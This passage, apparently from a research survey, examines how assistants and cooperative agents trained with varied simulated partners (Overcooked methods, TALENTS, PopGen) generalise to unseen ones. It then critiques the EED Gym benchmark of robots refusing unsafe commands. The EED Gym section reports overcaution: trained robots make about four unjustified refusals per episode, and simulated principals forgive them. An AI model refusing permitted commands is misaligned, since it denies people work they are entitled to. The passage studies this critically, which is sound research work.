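The averages don't show who gains and who loses. A principal who wants X always gets it from the pragmatic assistant and never from the literal one, whether or not she means her move as a signal, because placing a block at the side is her only sensible move. The reply is right that the pragmatic assistant gives people more control, since anyone who knows how it interprets their actions can get either shape. But people who want the more common shape and don't know to put their block on top can end up worse off than with a literal assistant.

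An assistant that can ask does not have to choose between the two readings. After a block at the side, a literal assistant with $b = 0.25$ has a 60 per cent chance of completing the right shape and scores 1.2 points on average. A reliable answer to "Which shape do you want?" would raise the average to 2, so asking is worthwhile if it loses the principal less than 0.8 points.

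## Training on several kinds of principal and testing on others

An assistant that asks questions has to interpret the answers, and it learns how from the principals it is trained with. Its designer chooses those principals and decides what counts as serving them well. Both choices affect how the assistant treats people unlike those principals.

### Four training aims

Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the average return when an assistant with policy $\pi$ serves a principal of type $\theta$, and $\pi^*_\theta$ for the best response to that type. A designer who trains on several types can pursue four aims:

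- **Best average:** choose the policy with the highest $\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,J_\theta(\pi)$, where $p(\theta)$ is the share of principals who are of type $\theta$.
- **Best worst case:** choose the policy with the highest $\min_\theta J_\theta(\pi)$, the return of the type it serves worst.
- **Least regret:** choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is $J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - J_\theta(\pi)$, the amount a principal loses because the assistant did not use the best response to her type.
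- **Adaptation to the inferred type:** let the assistant estimate $\theta$ from what the principal does or says, and act on the estimate.

Adaptation is a way of acting, so a designer can combine it with any of the other aims.

Suppose action a is worth 10 to type 1 and nothing to type 2, action b is the reverse, and action c is worth 6 to everyone. The assistant can also ask the principal which type she is, with a penalty of 0.5. Type 1 makes up 90 per cent of the training population.

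| Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Always b | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Always c | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Ask, then a or b | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, action a has the best average but gives type 2 nothing. Action c is best on both the worst-case and least-regret measures, though type 1 loses 4 points. If everyone answers truthfully, asking is better than any single action on all three measures.

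The worst-case and least-regret aims lead to different choices when some principals are hard to help. Suppose type 2 gets only 1 point from b or c, and nothing from a. Under the worst-case aim, the assistant picks c, which gives up 4 of type 1's points to gain 1 for type 2. Under the least-regret aim, it picks a, because then no type ends up more than 1 point short of its best result.

With the original payoffs, we can add a type 3, absent from training, who wants b but answers the question as type 1 does. The asking policy chooses a for her, so she gets $-0.5$, while c would have given her 6. If the ratio of type 1 to type 2 stays the same, asking still has the best average payoff until type 3 makes up 35 per cent of principals. More training on types 1 and 2 would not reveal the problem, because the assistant already interprets their answers correctly.

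### Why a fixed policy can fail

*Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) studies least regret for an assistant that sees rewards only during development. After release, it sees what the user does but not how well the result suits her. The paper proves that the regret of the best policy that does not adapt can be arbitrarily large. In the example, if c is unavailable and the assistant cannot ask, the best it can do is pick a or b with equal probability, which leaves each type with a regret of 5. This regret grows with the payoffs, so it would be 500 if they were 1,000 instead of 10.

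Their remedy is to compute a best response to each of many training types. After release, the assistant estimates the user's type from her actions and uses the best response to the nearest training type. A second version replaces this collection of policies with one neural network that takes the estimated type as an input. If the type whose best response the assistant uses is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the user's true type, her loss is at most

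$$\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{I\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\;r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how sharply rewards and behaviour change between similar types. $I$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The loss shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, but the guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in their experiment, no policy can earn more than $100\,r_{\max}$. The second term alone exceeds that limit unless $I\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}$ is below 0.01.

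Ghosh and colleagues tested assistants with 441 types of simulated user. The user collects two kinds of fruit on a small grid, each worth between $-1$ and 1 to her, and the assistant helps while trying not to get in her way. The best fixed policies avoided both fruits and the user, so they didn't help users who wanted fruit. The adaptive assistants had much lower worst-case regret.

Their estimates of the user's type were sometimes poor, usually because different types behaved alike. For example, a user who dislikes both fruits avoids them whether the dislike is mild or strong. Confusing these two types does little harm, since the assistant should avoid both fruits for either user. Confusing type 3 with type 1 does serious harm, because they need different actions from the assistant. The grid experiment could not include a type 3, because every user chose her actions by the kind of rule that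 the assistant's inference method assumes.

### Practising with difficult people

A designer can also make difficult principals more common in training than they are in the population. Osa and Harada (2024) did this in *Robustifying a Policy in Multi-Agent RL with Diverse Cooperative Behaviors*, using simulated robots that feed a person with impaired movement. The robot and the care-receiver learn together and share one reward, so ordinary training prepares the robot for only one way the care-receiver might behave while being fed.

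Osa and Harada gave the care-receiver a style, set by two numbers that stay fixed throughout an episode, and a bonus for behaving recognisably differently in each style. The styles differ in how she turns her head towards the spoon. In about half of the training episodes, the program samples several styles and uses the one with the lowest predicted reward. In the rest, it picks a style at random. This is an approximate way to maximise the worst-case reward.

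They then paired the robots with care-receivers who had learned separately, using a different algorithm. The average returns for four models of robot were:

| Training | PR2 | Jaco | Baxter | Sawyer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No varied styles | 47.0 | 81.7 | 60.3 | 49.1 | 59.5 |
| Varied styles, chosen at random | 87.8 | 84.6 | 103.0 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Varied styles, difficult ones favoured | 77.1 | 89.1 | 104.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

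Osa and Harada conclude that favouring difficult styles makes the robot more robust. In these results, though, nearly all of the gain came from simply having varied styles. Favouring difficult ones added about 1 point on average and lowered the PR2 robot's return. It added about 20 points with another learning algorithm, which did worse overall. The returns are also averages over care-receivers, so they do not show whether the worst-served person benefited.

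### Overcooked and the failure of self-play

Most of the evidence on varied training partners comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Researchers call the other player a partner instead of a principal. Both players usually know the goal, so the game tests whether an assistant can work with how people act more than whether it can learn what they want.

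Agents trained by self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves, had already beaten experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst can only gain from an opponent's mistake. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because the opponent errs. In the matching cooperative example, the agent counts on its partner to help it earn 8 points, but the partner errs and both get 1.

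Researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and built two models that imitate the players, one as a training partner and the other as a test partner. Agents trained by self-play or in a population that practised together did far worse with the test model than with themselves. Agents that had practised with the training model did much better with the test model.

Sixty real people then played with one agent each. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The differences were smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around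 them.

### Building a varied population

The population in this experiment may have failed because its members became too similar. They trained with one another, and the method regularly replaced the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Later methods deliberately make partners different:

- Fictitious Co-Play, from 2021, trains several self-play agents separately and keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each as extra partners.
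- Maximum Entropy Population-based Training gives partners a bonus for acting differently from one another.
- CoMeDi adds partners that play well with themselves but badly with the existing ones.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* also describes E3T, which makes partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions, so it needs no prepared population.

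 That 2026 paper attributes the benefit of all these methods to the variety of behaviour that the agent meets in training.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi's average score was higher than the 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner.

Partners who differ in skill may still want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play kept adding onions anyway, making mixed soups that were worth nothing.

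Separate training runs do not guarantee variety either. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) examined groups of four self-play agents in a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks. The groups covered an average of only 2.8 landmarks, and in one group all four agents preferred the same one. In Overcooked, the self-play agents mostly fetched onions and filled pots. A new agent trained with them never learned to put onions in a pot and scored zero with partners that only served soup.

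#### Choosing partners by regret

A program that searches for difficult partners can find useless ones. If it is designed only to lower the team's score, it can produce partners that sabotage the game. Some methods have produced partners that cooperate only after the other player makes a particular move.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) prevents sabotage by limiting the search to partners that a generative model trained on cooperative play can produce. Even then, a search for the worst case mostly returned to one group of low-scoring partners, including one that stood still in a corner. Like the hard-to-help type 2, such a partner keeps the score low whatever the agent does, so the agent learns little from practising with it.

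Their method, GOAT, instead searches for partners that produce high regret. It estimates regret as the partner's score when playing with a copy of itself, minus its score with the agent in training. Two partners that stand still score nothing together, so their estimated regret is not high and the search does not favour them. In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with two kinds of ingredient. In a simpler kitchen, the two methods did not differ significantly.

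With this estimate of regret, the search would tend to overlook partners who are good at one job and depend on someone else for the rest. For example, two partners that only fill pots never serve a soup, so the estimate gives them zero regret, although either could do well with an agent that serves.

#### The worst held-out partner

PopGen, the method that Teiletche and colleagues propose, uses a language model to describe different ways to play, such as specialising in taking onions to the pot, and to write a program for each. The model then checks whether each program's play matches its description, and a second model suggests improvements to those that do not. The agent trains with four of these partners, which appear in 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of episodes, ordered from the one it does worst with to the one it does best with. This weighting is a compromise between the best-average and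 worst-case aims.

The researchers wrote four test partners by hand for each of four games, and the language model never saw them. PopGen had the highest average score in every game, and the highest score with the worst partner. In Overcooked, the scores over five runs were:

| Held-out partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fills pots | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Fills pots and starts cooking | 341 | 81 | 242 |
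| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 121 | 86 | 63 |
| Worst partner in each run | 31 | 11 | 0 |

PopGen averages higher than CoMeDi in Overcooked only because of its score with the partner that fills pots and starts cooking. With the other three partners, CoMeDi averages 88 and PopGen 47. PopGen's worst-partner score also had a standard deviation of 45 across runs, so it must have been about 11 or lower in at least one run.

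To study population size, Teiletche and colleagues always trained with eight partners but varied how many of them were distinct. With only one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score was higher, averaging at most 39. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average score by 34 per cent, and further additions helped little.

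Four partners may be enough in Overcooked because the kitchen has only a few jobs, but principals vary in more ways. Four traits with three levels each make 81 combinations, before counting differences in what people want. PopGen's test partners were also all programs, and the paper says a study with people is still necessary.

### Adapting when the partner changes

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) presents TALENTS, a system that adapts to new partners. It learns from recorded games to predict what a player will do next, and groups similar styles of play into clusters. The agent then practises a response to each cluster. With a new partner, it keeps a weight for each cluster and responds to the one with the highest weight.

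After each action by the partner, TALENTS updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde{w}_k \propto w_k\,p_k^{\eta}, \qquad w_k^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that cluster $k$ gave to the action, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and $\alpha$ is a small share of the weight that the system spreads evenly over all clusters. With $\eta = 1$, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step allows for a partner who changes.

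Suppose there are two clusters, and each action is four times as likely under one as under the other. After ten actions that fit the first cluster, Bayes' rule alone puts the odds in its favour at about a million to one. If the partner then switches, the second cluster becomes more likely only after eleven contrary actions. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this takes three. But the agent also switches when a partner merely slips three times in a row, though it soon switches back.

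Li and colleagues tested this by switching halfway through a game to a partner that played differently. A version of TALENTS without the second step kept playing as if it still had the original partner, and its score dropped noticeably in the second half. The second step therefore helps with an inconsistent principal whose preferences change, but not with one whose choices only fluctuate.

TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens with 12 held-out partners that preferred different kitchen jobs. GAMMA, which trains with generated partners but does not cluster them, averaged 323, and a single best response to the whole population averaged 195. The order reversed in a kitchen that forces each player into a fixed role, where TALENTS scored 28, GAMMA 41 and the single best response 70. Li and colleagues suggest that preparing for many kinds of partner, including uncooperative ones, may be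 a disadvantage where success depends on keeping to a role. In a study with 119 people in three kitchens, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives.

TALENTS has a theoretical guarantee that it will do nearly as well with an unfamiliar partner as it would by using the closest known strategy. But its update measures closeness by how well a cluster predicts the partner's actions, not by how well the matching response serves her. Type 3, who behaves like type 1 but needs a different action, would fit type 1's cluster perfectly and get the wrong response.

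### Varying the environment as well

An agent that trains with many partners in one kitchen may learn habits that work only in that kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suspected that training in many kitchens would force even self-play agents to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues had found this largely true. The paper's own method, CECP, varies both partners and environments.

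The first experiment used a simple game in which two players must choose between two goals and stop at the same one. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. A self-play agent trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

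Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, although four of them had trained in the two test kitchens and CECP had not. The variety of CECP's training partners probably does not explain its higher score. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, they scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's partners (0.31) and well below CoMeDi's (0.43).

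CECP did worse without an extra training task, predicting the next state of the game, which requires the agent to anticipate its partner. The researchers could also read the partner's skill level from the agent's internal state, and the agent adjusted its behavior to that level. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled enough to help fill it, but otherwise preferred to complete another pot itself.

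### Levels of held-out test

"Unseen partner" can mean anything from a new copy of a familiar partner to a real person. The traveller from the earlier example, with time weight $w_t$ and missed-connection weight $w_r$, shows how the levels differ:

| Who is new | Example | What the assistant must handle |
|---|---|---|
| New individuals of known types | Another patient, cautious traveller | Random variation in behaviour |
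| New combinations of familiar trait values | C, as impatient as B and as cautious as A | Traits that pull in different directions |
| Trait values outside the training range | $w_t = 8$, when training stopped at 3 | Trade-offs more extreme than any in training |
| New ways of responding | Someone who says yes to every suggestion out of politeness | Answers with a different meaning |
| Real people | Any actual traveller | All of these at once, and change over time |

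A policy can pass one level and fail the next. For example, always booking the sure trip for cautious people works for C but fails for the traveller whose $w_t$ is 8.

Many tests of new partners stay near the top of this table. Carroll and colleagues trained their second human model to imitate other recordings of the same kind of player. Many of the 441 types in the fruit experiment were not in training, but all of them lie within the range that the training types covered. The held-out partners for TALENTS are closer to new combinations, because each had its own mix of preferences for kitchen jobs. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tests teams of two and three separately on familiar partner styles and on styles outside the training distribution.

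Partners that acquired their behaviour in a different way from the training partners are a harder test. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired agents in Overcooked with partners trained by other methods. Agents from most earlier methods scored substantially lower with these partners than with new partners trained by their own method. A test that only changes the random seed used to train the partners can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

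Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, tested their agent with unseen simulated partners, a model that imitates human players, and real people. It outperformed the alternatives in all three settings. Testing with real people is the only test that does not depend on a designer's idea of how people might differ. Real people do not always produce the lowest scores, though, because they can adapt to an agent's habits, as they did in the 2019 study.

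Even a test with real people can miss unusual ones. If one person in a hundred has a particular combination of traits, a random sample of 73 has only a 52 per cent chance of including any of them, and a single person would barely change the average. To learn how an assistant treats such people, researchers have to recruit them deliberately and report their results separately.

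## A refusal experiment with four training personas and three held-out ones

An assistant that doubts an order can obey, ask or override, but it can also refuse, explain why, or suggest something safer. *When Robots Say No: The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduced the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym (EED Gym), a simulator in which robots learn to make these choices. HRI, a conference on human-robot interaction, accepted the paper for 2026.

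The robots train with four personas and then face three new ones, including one who is cautious but impatient and one who is reckless and ignores advice. The robots' scores fall sharply, but the test also changes several other things, so the new personas may account for only part of the fall.

### How the simulator works

At each step, the principal gives the robot a command with a risk between 0 and 1, and the robot sees a noisy estimate of that risk. It then picks one of seven actions. It can comply, refuse without a reason, or refuse with a neutral, empathic or constructive ("no, but...") explanation. It can also ask for clarification, which reduces its uncertainty, or propose an alternative.

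The simulator tracks the principal's trust in the robot, from 0 to 1, and two measures of her mood: valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how agitated she is). Trust follows a leaky update, which in its usual form is

$$\text{trust}_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{trust}_t + \lambda\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the trust that the latest action would earn by itself and $\lambda$ sets the speed of change. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a robot with trust of 0.9 that does something worth 0.3 drops to 0.84.

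A threshold $\tau_t$ determines how much risk justifies a refusal, and it shifts with the principal's trust and valence. Fewer refusals should be justified when the threshold is higher. A command with a risk of 0.6 justifies refusal when the threshold is 0.5 but not when it is 0.7.

The robot's reward at each step is

$$\begin{aligned} R_t ={}& w_{\text{task}}\,\Delta\text{prog}_t - w_{\text{safety}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{violation}] - w_{\text{blame}}\,b_t - w_{\text{trust}}\,H_t \\ &- w_{\text{refuse}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{refuse}] - w_{\text{clarify}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{clarify}] + w_{\text{explain}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{explain}] \\ &+ w_{\text{alt}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{alternative}] + w_{\text{style}}\,s_t + w_{\text{just}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{refuse a risky command}]. \end{aligned}$$

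Each $w$ is a weight, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the event in brackets happens and 0 otherwise. The reward rises with progress on the task, $\Delta\text{prog}_t$, and falls with safety violations and blame, $b_t$. Refusing and asking for clarification lower it slightly, while explanations, alternatives and a suitable style, $s_t$, raise it. Because explanations raise the reward directly, a trained robot's habit of explaining is not evidence that explanations help.

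The term $H_t$ penalises trust that is too low or too high:

$$H_t = \max\{0,\; l - \text{trust}_t,\; \text{trust}_t - h\}.$$

The limits $l$ and $h$ are 0.6 and 0.8, so trust values of 0.5 and 0.9 each produce a penalty of 0.1 before weighting.

### The people behind the trust model

Kuzmenko and Shvai based the trust model on a study of 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. Each person read ten short scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky command, in places such as hospitals and warehouses. In each scenario, the robot gave one of three responses, chosen at random, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 7:

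| Robot's response | Average trust, 1 to 7 | Same rating on the simulator's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the unsafe command | 2.84 | 0.31 |
| Refuses, citing concern about harm | 6.11 | 0.85 |
| Refuses and proposes a safer alternative | 6.20 | 0.87 |

All the ratings together averaged about 0.70, which became the centre of the 0.6–0.8 band. This target depends on how often the study showed each response. If half of the scenarios had shown the obedient robot instead of about a third, the same ratings would have put the target near 0.58. The band is meant to discourage excessive trust, but it also penalises the level of trust that participants gave to both kinds of sensible refusal.

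Another study supports the finding that people trust a justified refusal more than obedience. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 people at US naval research centres to compare two warehouse robots. A worker told each robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One obeyed, while the other refused and cited safety regulations. Participants rated the refusing robot's trustworthiness at 3.75 out of 5 and the obedient robot's at 2.84, on a scale starting at 0, though they found the refusing robot slightly less predictable.

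Neither study included a refusal of a harmless command. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that unwarranted refusals could make people trust a robot less than one that always obeys. EED Gym therefore has no human data on how trust changes when a robot refuses too much, one of the main failures it is supposed to measure. Its human study also left out requests for clarification, refusals without a reason and neutral explanations.

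Trust may also change differently during a real interaction. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone else, whom the player could not see. It told half of the players only that it was busy and gave the others the reason. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points:

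| What the robot told players | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust but helped trust recover. A simulator that applies an explanation's benefit immediately would miss this delay. The result may differ from the scenario studies because their readers could see the danger themselves, while the players had to rely on what the robot told them. The robot in the game refused only once, whereas robots in EED Gym often refuse more than a dozen times in an episode, which may leave trust little time to recover.

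### The seven personas

Each persona has a score for four traits:

| Persona | Risk tolerance | Impatience | Receptivity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Impatient, receptive | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| *Range in training* | *0.2 to 0.8* | *0.3 to 0.7* | *0.4 to 0.9* | *0.7 to 0.9* |
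| Held out: unpredictable, detached | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Held out: risky, impatient, unreceptive | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Held out: cautious, impatient, receptive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The trait names suggest personalities, but each trait sets one parameter of the simulator:

- Risk tolerance sets $p_{\text{viol}}$, the probability that obeying a risky command causes a safety violation.
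- Impatience sets $\sigma$, the amount of noise in the robot's risk estimate.
- Receptivity sets $c_{\text{trust}}$, which controls how trust shifts the refusal threshold.
- Consistency sets $c_{\text{val}}$, which controls how valence shifts the threshold.

An impatient principal therefore makes the robot's view of the risk less accurate, perhaps because hurried commands contain less information. In the usual models of patience, she would instead discount later rewards. An inconsistent principal's mood has a different effect on which refusals count as justified, but her commands don't contradict each other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about principals whose choices do contradict each other, even though one held-out persona is called unpredictable.

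### Results with the training personas

The main safety measure is the unsafe compliance rate, the share of risky commands that the robot obeys, causing a violation. Another measure, F1, scores how well the robot's refusals match the justified ones by combining precision (the share of its refusals that were justified) with recall (the share of commands it should have refused that it did refuse). A perfect F1 is 1.

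Kuzmenko and Shvai first compared four fixed rules with a robot trained by PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The first rule always complies, the second refuses when the estimated risk is high, the third also uses the principal's valence, and the fourth uses a formula fitted to the human study.

| Policy | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Share of refusals justified | F1 | Trust |
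|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | – | 0 | 0.16 |
| Refuse by risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Refuse by valence | 25.9% | 10.7 | 86% | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Refuse by human-study formula | 24.9% | 10.8 | 87% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Plain PPO | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | 0.75 | 0.98 |

PPO was far safer than the rules, but its refusals were no more accurate by F1. It made about four unjustified refusals per episode, while the risk rule made about one. The simulated principals' trust in PPO was still close to the maximum, so they apparently forgive unjustified refusals easily, at least when the robot phrases them well. Nobody has checked whether real people would be as forgiving.

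More frequent refusal only partly explains why PPO was safer. Its F1 and precision imply that it refused about 72 per cent of the commands that justified refusal, yet hardly any risky commands caused harm. It must have handled most of the rest by asking for clarification or proposing an alternative. F1 counts those responses as missed refusals, even though they may have served the principal better.

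### Results in the stress test

The stress test uses the three held-out personas and disturbs the simulator. Kuzmenko and Shvai compared plain PPO with three variants. PPO-LSTM adds a memory of earlier steps. Masked PPO removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses. Lagrangian PPO adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjusts the penalty's size during training to keep violations below a limit. They also retrained plain PPO after removing one component at a time. Each cell in the table below gives the number for the training personas first, then the number for the stress test.

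| Robot | Unsafe compliance, % | Refusals per episode | F1 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.7 → 9.9 | 14.2 → 27.9 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.46 |
| PPO-LSTM | 1.9 → 11.4 | 16.6 → 25.5 | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| Masked PPO | 1.3 → 8.3 | 15.6 → 31.2 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.99 → 0.58 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.5 → 8.9 | 16.9 → 30.1 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.97 → 0.46 |
| Plain PPO without valence and arousal | 3.1 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 18 | 0.76 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.29 |
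| Plain PPO without clarifying or alternatives | 5.0 → 12.5 | 13.0 → 19.3 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.90 → 0.36 |
| Plain PPO without a training curriculum | 1.5 → 8.8 | 16.7 → 30.1 | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.98 → 0.46 |
| Plain PPO without the trust penalty | 1.2 → 8.4 | 16.6 → 30.8 | 0.81 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.54 |

Unsafe compliance rose about sixfold for all four algorithms, and their ranking stayed the same. Plain PPO's trust fell from 0.94 to 0.46, but the two values are equally bad by the benchmark's standard because both are 0.14 outside the target band, the first above it and the second below.

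Masked PPO still had an unsafe compliance rate of 1.3 per cent with the training personas and 8.3 per cent in the stress test, contrary to the abstract's claim that masking "eliminates unsafe compliance". A mask that relies on the noisy risk estimate cannot block a dangerous command when the estimate is low. Masking also did no better than the much simpler change of removing the trust penalty from plain PPO, which gave rates of 1.2 and 8.4 per cent with a similar number of refusals.

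The small differences between algorithms are also uncertain. Plain PPO's rate with the training personas was 0.5 per cent in the comparison with fixed rules and 1.7 per cent here. That gap is larger than any between the four algorithms. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe Lagrangian PPO as more cautious and masked PPO as more balanced, but masked PPO refused slightly more often in the stress test.

Removing the robot's access to the principal's mood had a much larger effect, as did removing its options to clarify and propose alternatives. Both changes increased unsafe compliance and reduced trust in the stress test. Without clarification and alternatives, F1 was only 0.46 even with the training personas. This supports giving an assistant options besides obeying and refusing. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Kuzmenko and Shvai modelled how principals respond to clarification and did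 not observe real people's responses.

### Why the scores fell

#### Several changes at once

The stress test runs each of the three held-out personas under nine conditions. One condition leaves the simulator unchanged. Two set the noise in the risk estimate to 0.20 or 0.60, and two set the violation probability to 0.10 or 0.95. Three change how trust or valence shifts the threshold, and the last changes all four parameters together. The published scores average over all pairs of persona and condition. If every condition counts equally, only one ninth of each average (3 of 27 pairs) comes from testing a held-out persona without any other disturbance.

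These conditions change the same four parameters that the traits set. The listed numbers appear to replace a persona's own values, since adding 0.95 to most probabilities would give more than 1. If so, the final condition gives all three held-out personas the same noise, violation probability and threshold settings, and the cautious and reckless principals differ in little except the description the robot receives.

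In the stress test, robots refused more often and also caused more harm. Noise in their risk estimates could explain much of this pattern, whereas a change in caution alone would move refusals and harm in opposite directions. If a robot refuses whenever the estimated risk is above 0.5, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20, it accepts a command with a true risk of 0.8 about 7 per cent of the time and refuses one with a true risk of 0.2 equally often. With a standard deviation of 0.60, both error rates rise to about 31 per cent, even if the principal has not changed.

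The conditions that change the threshold can also lower F1 even if the robot behaves the same way, because a refusal justified under one threshold may be unjustified under another for the same command and risk.

Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that these conditions test robustness within the benchmark and do not reproduce the full range of real interactions.

#### New values and new combinations

Even without the added disturbances, the held-out personas would not isolate the effect of an unusual combination. Each of them falls outside the training range on at least two traits:

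- The unpredictable, detached persona is too low on impatience, receptivity and consistency.
- The risky, impatient, unreceptive persona is too high on risk tolerance and too low on receptivity and consistency.
- The cautious, impatient, receptive persona is too low on risk tolerance and too high on impatience.

The test therefore mixes new combinations of traits with values outside the training range, two levels of difficulty that the traveller examples treated separately. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "extrapolation" for coping with values outside the range. According to the survey, this is generally harder than coping with new combinations of familiar values, and there is no reason to expect standard methods to manage it. A robot could therefore fail with the cautious, impatient persona because it has never met anyone so cautious,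 yet handle the same combination well at familiar levels.

#### What the unsafe rate measures

The unsafe compliance rate also depends on more than the robot's choices:

$$\text{unsafe rate} = P(\text{obey} \mid \text{risky}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{obey, risky}).$$

A robot that obeys one risky command in ten has an unsafe rate of 1 per cent with a principal whose violation probability is 0.10, and 9.5 per cent with one whose violation probability is 0.95. It would look nearly ten times as dangerous with the second principal, although it obeys the same share of risky commands from both.

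This does not explain the whole increase. The rule that always complies had an unsafe rate of 70.2 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the risky commands it obeyed led to violations. If the same was true for plain PPO, it obeyed about 2.4 per cent of the risky commands from the training personas. In the stress test it must have obeyed at least 9.9 per cent, because only commands the robot obeys can cause violations. Plain PPO therefore probably became worse at avoiding dangerous commands, whether because of the personas or the noise.

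#### Telling the robot who it is facing

The robot also receives a numerical description of the persona. This makes the test easier in one respect than actual use, where an assistant usually has to work out from a person's behaviour that she is impatient or unreceptive.

But the descriptions may also cause failures. A neural network trained only on receptivity scores between 0.4 and 0.9 may respond erratically to a score of 0.2, even when the best action is one it learned in training. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports earlier experiments in which giving an agent direct information about its environment did not always help. A test that hid the descriptions could show whether they helped or hurt here.

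### A test that isolates unusual combinations

Researchers could first test the existing robots, without retraining them, on both the training and the held-out personas, each with and without the added disturbances. If scores fell nearly as much with the training personas once disturbances were added, the held-out personas would not be the main cause of the drop.

They could then test new combinations of familiar trait scores. The four training personas provide four scores for each of the four traits, which makes 256 combinations, and the robots trained on only four of them. For example, a cautious, impatient and receptive principal could have scores of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, which all occurred in training but never together.

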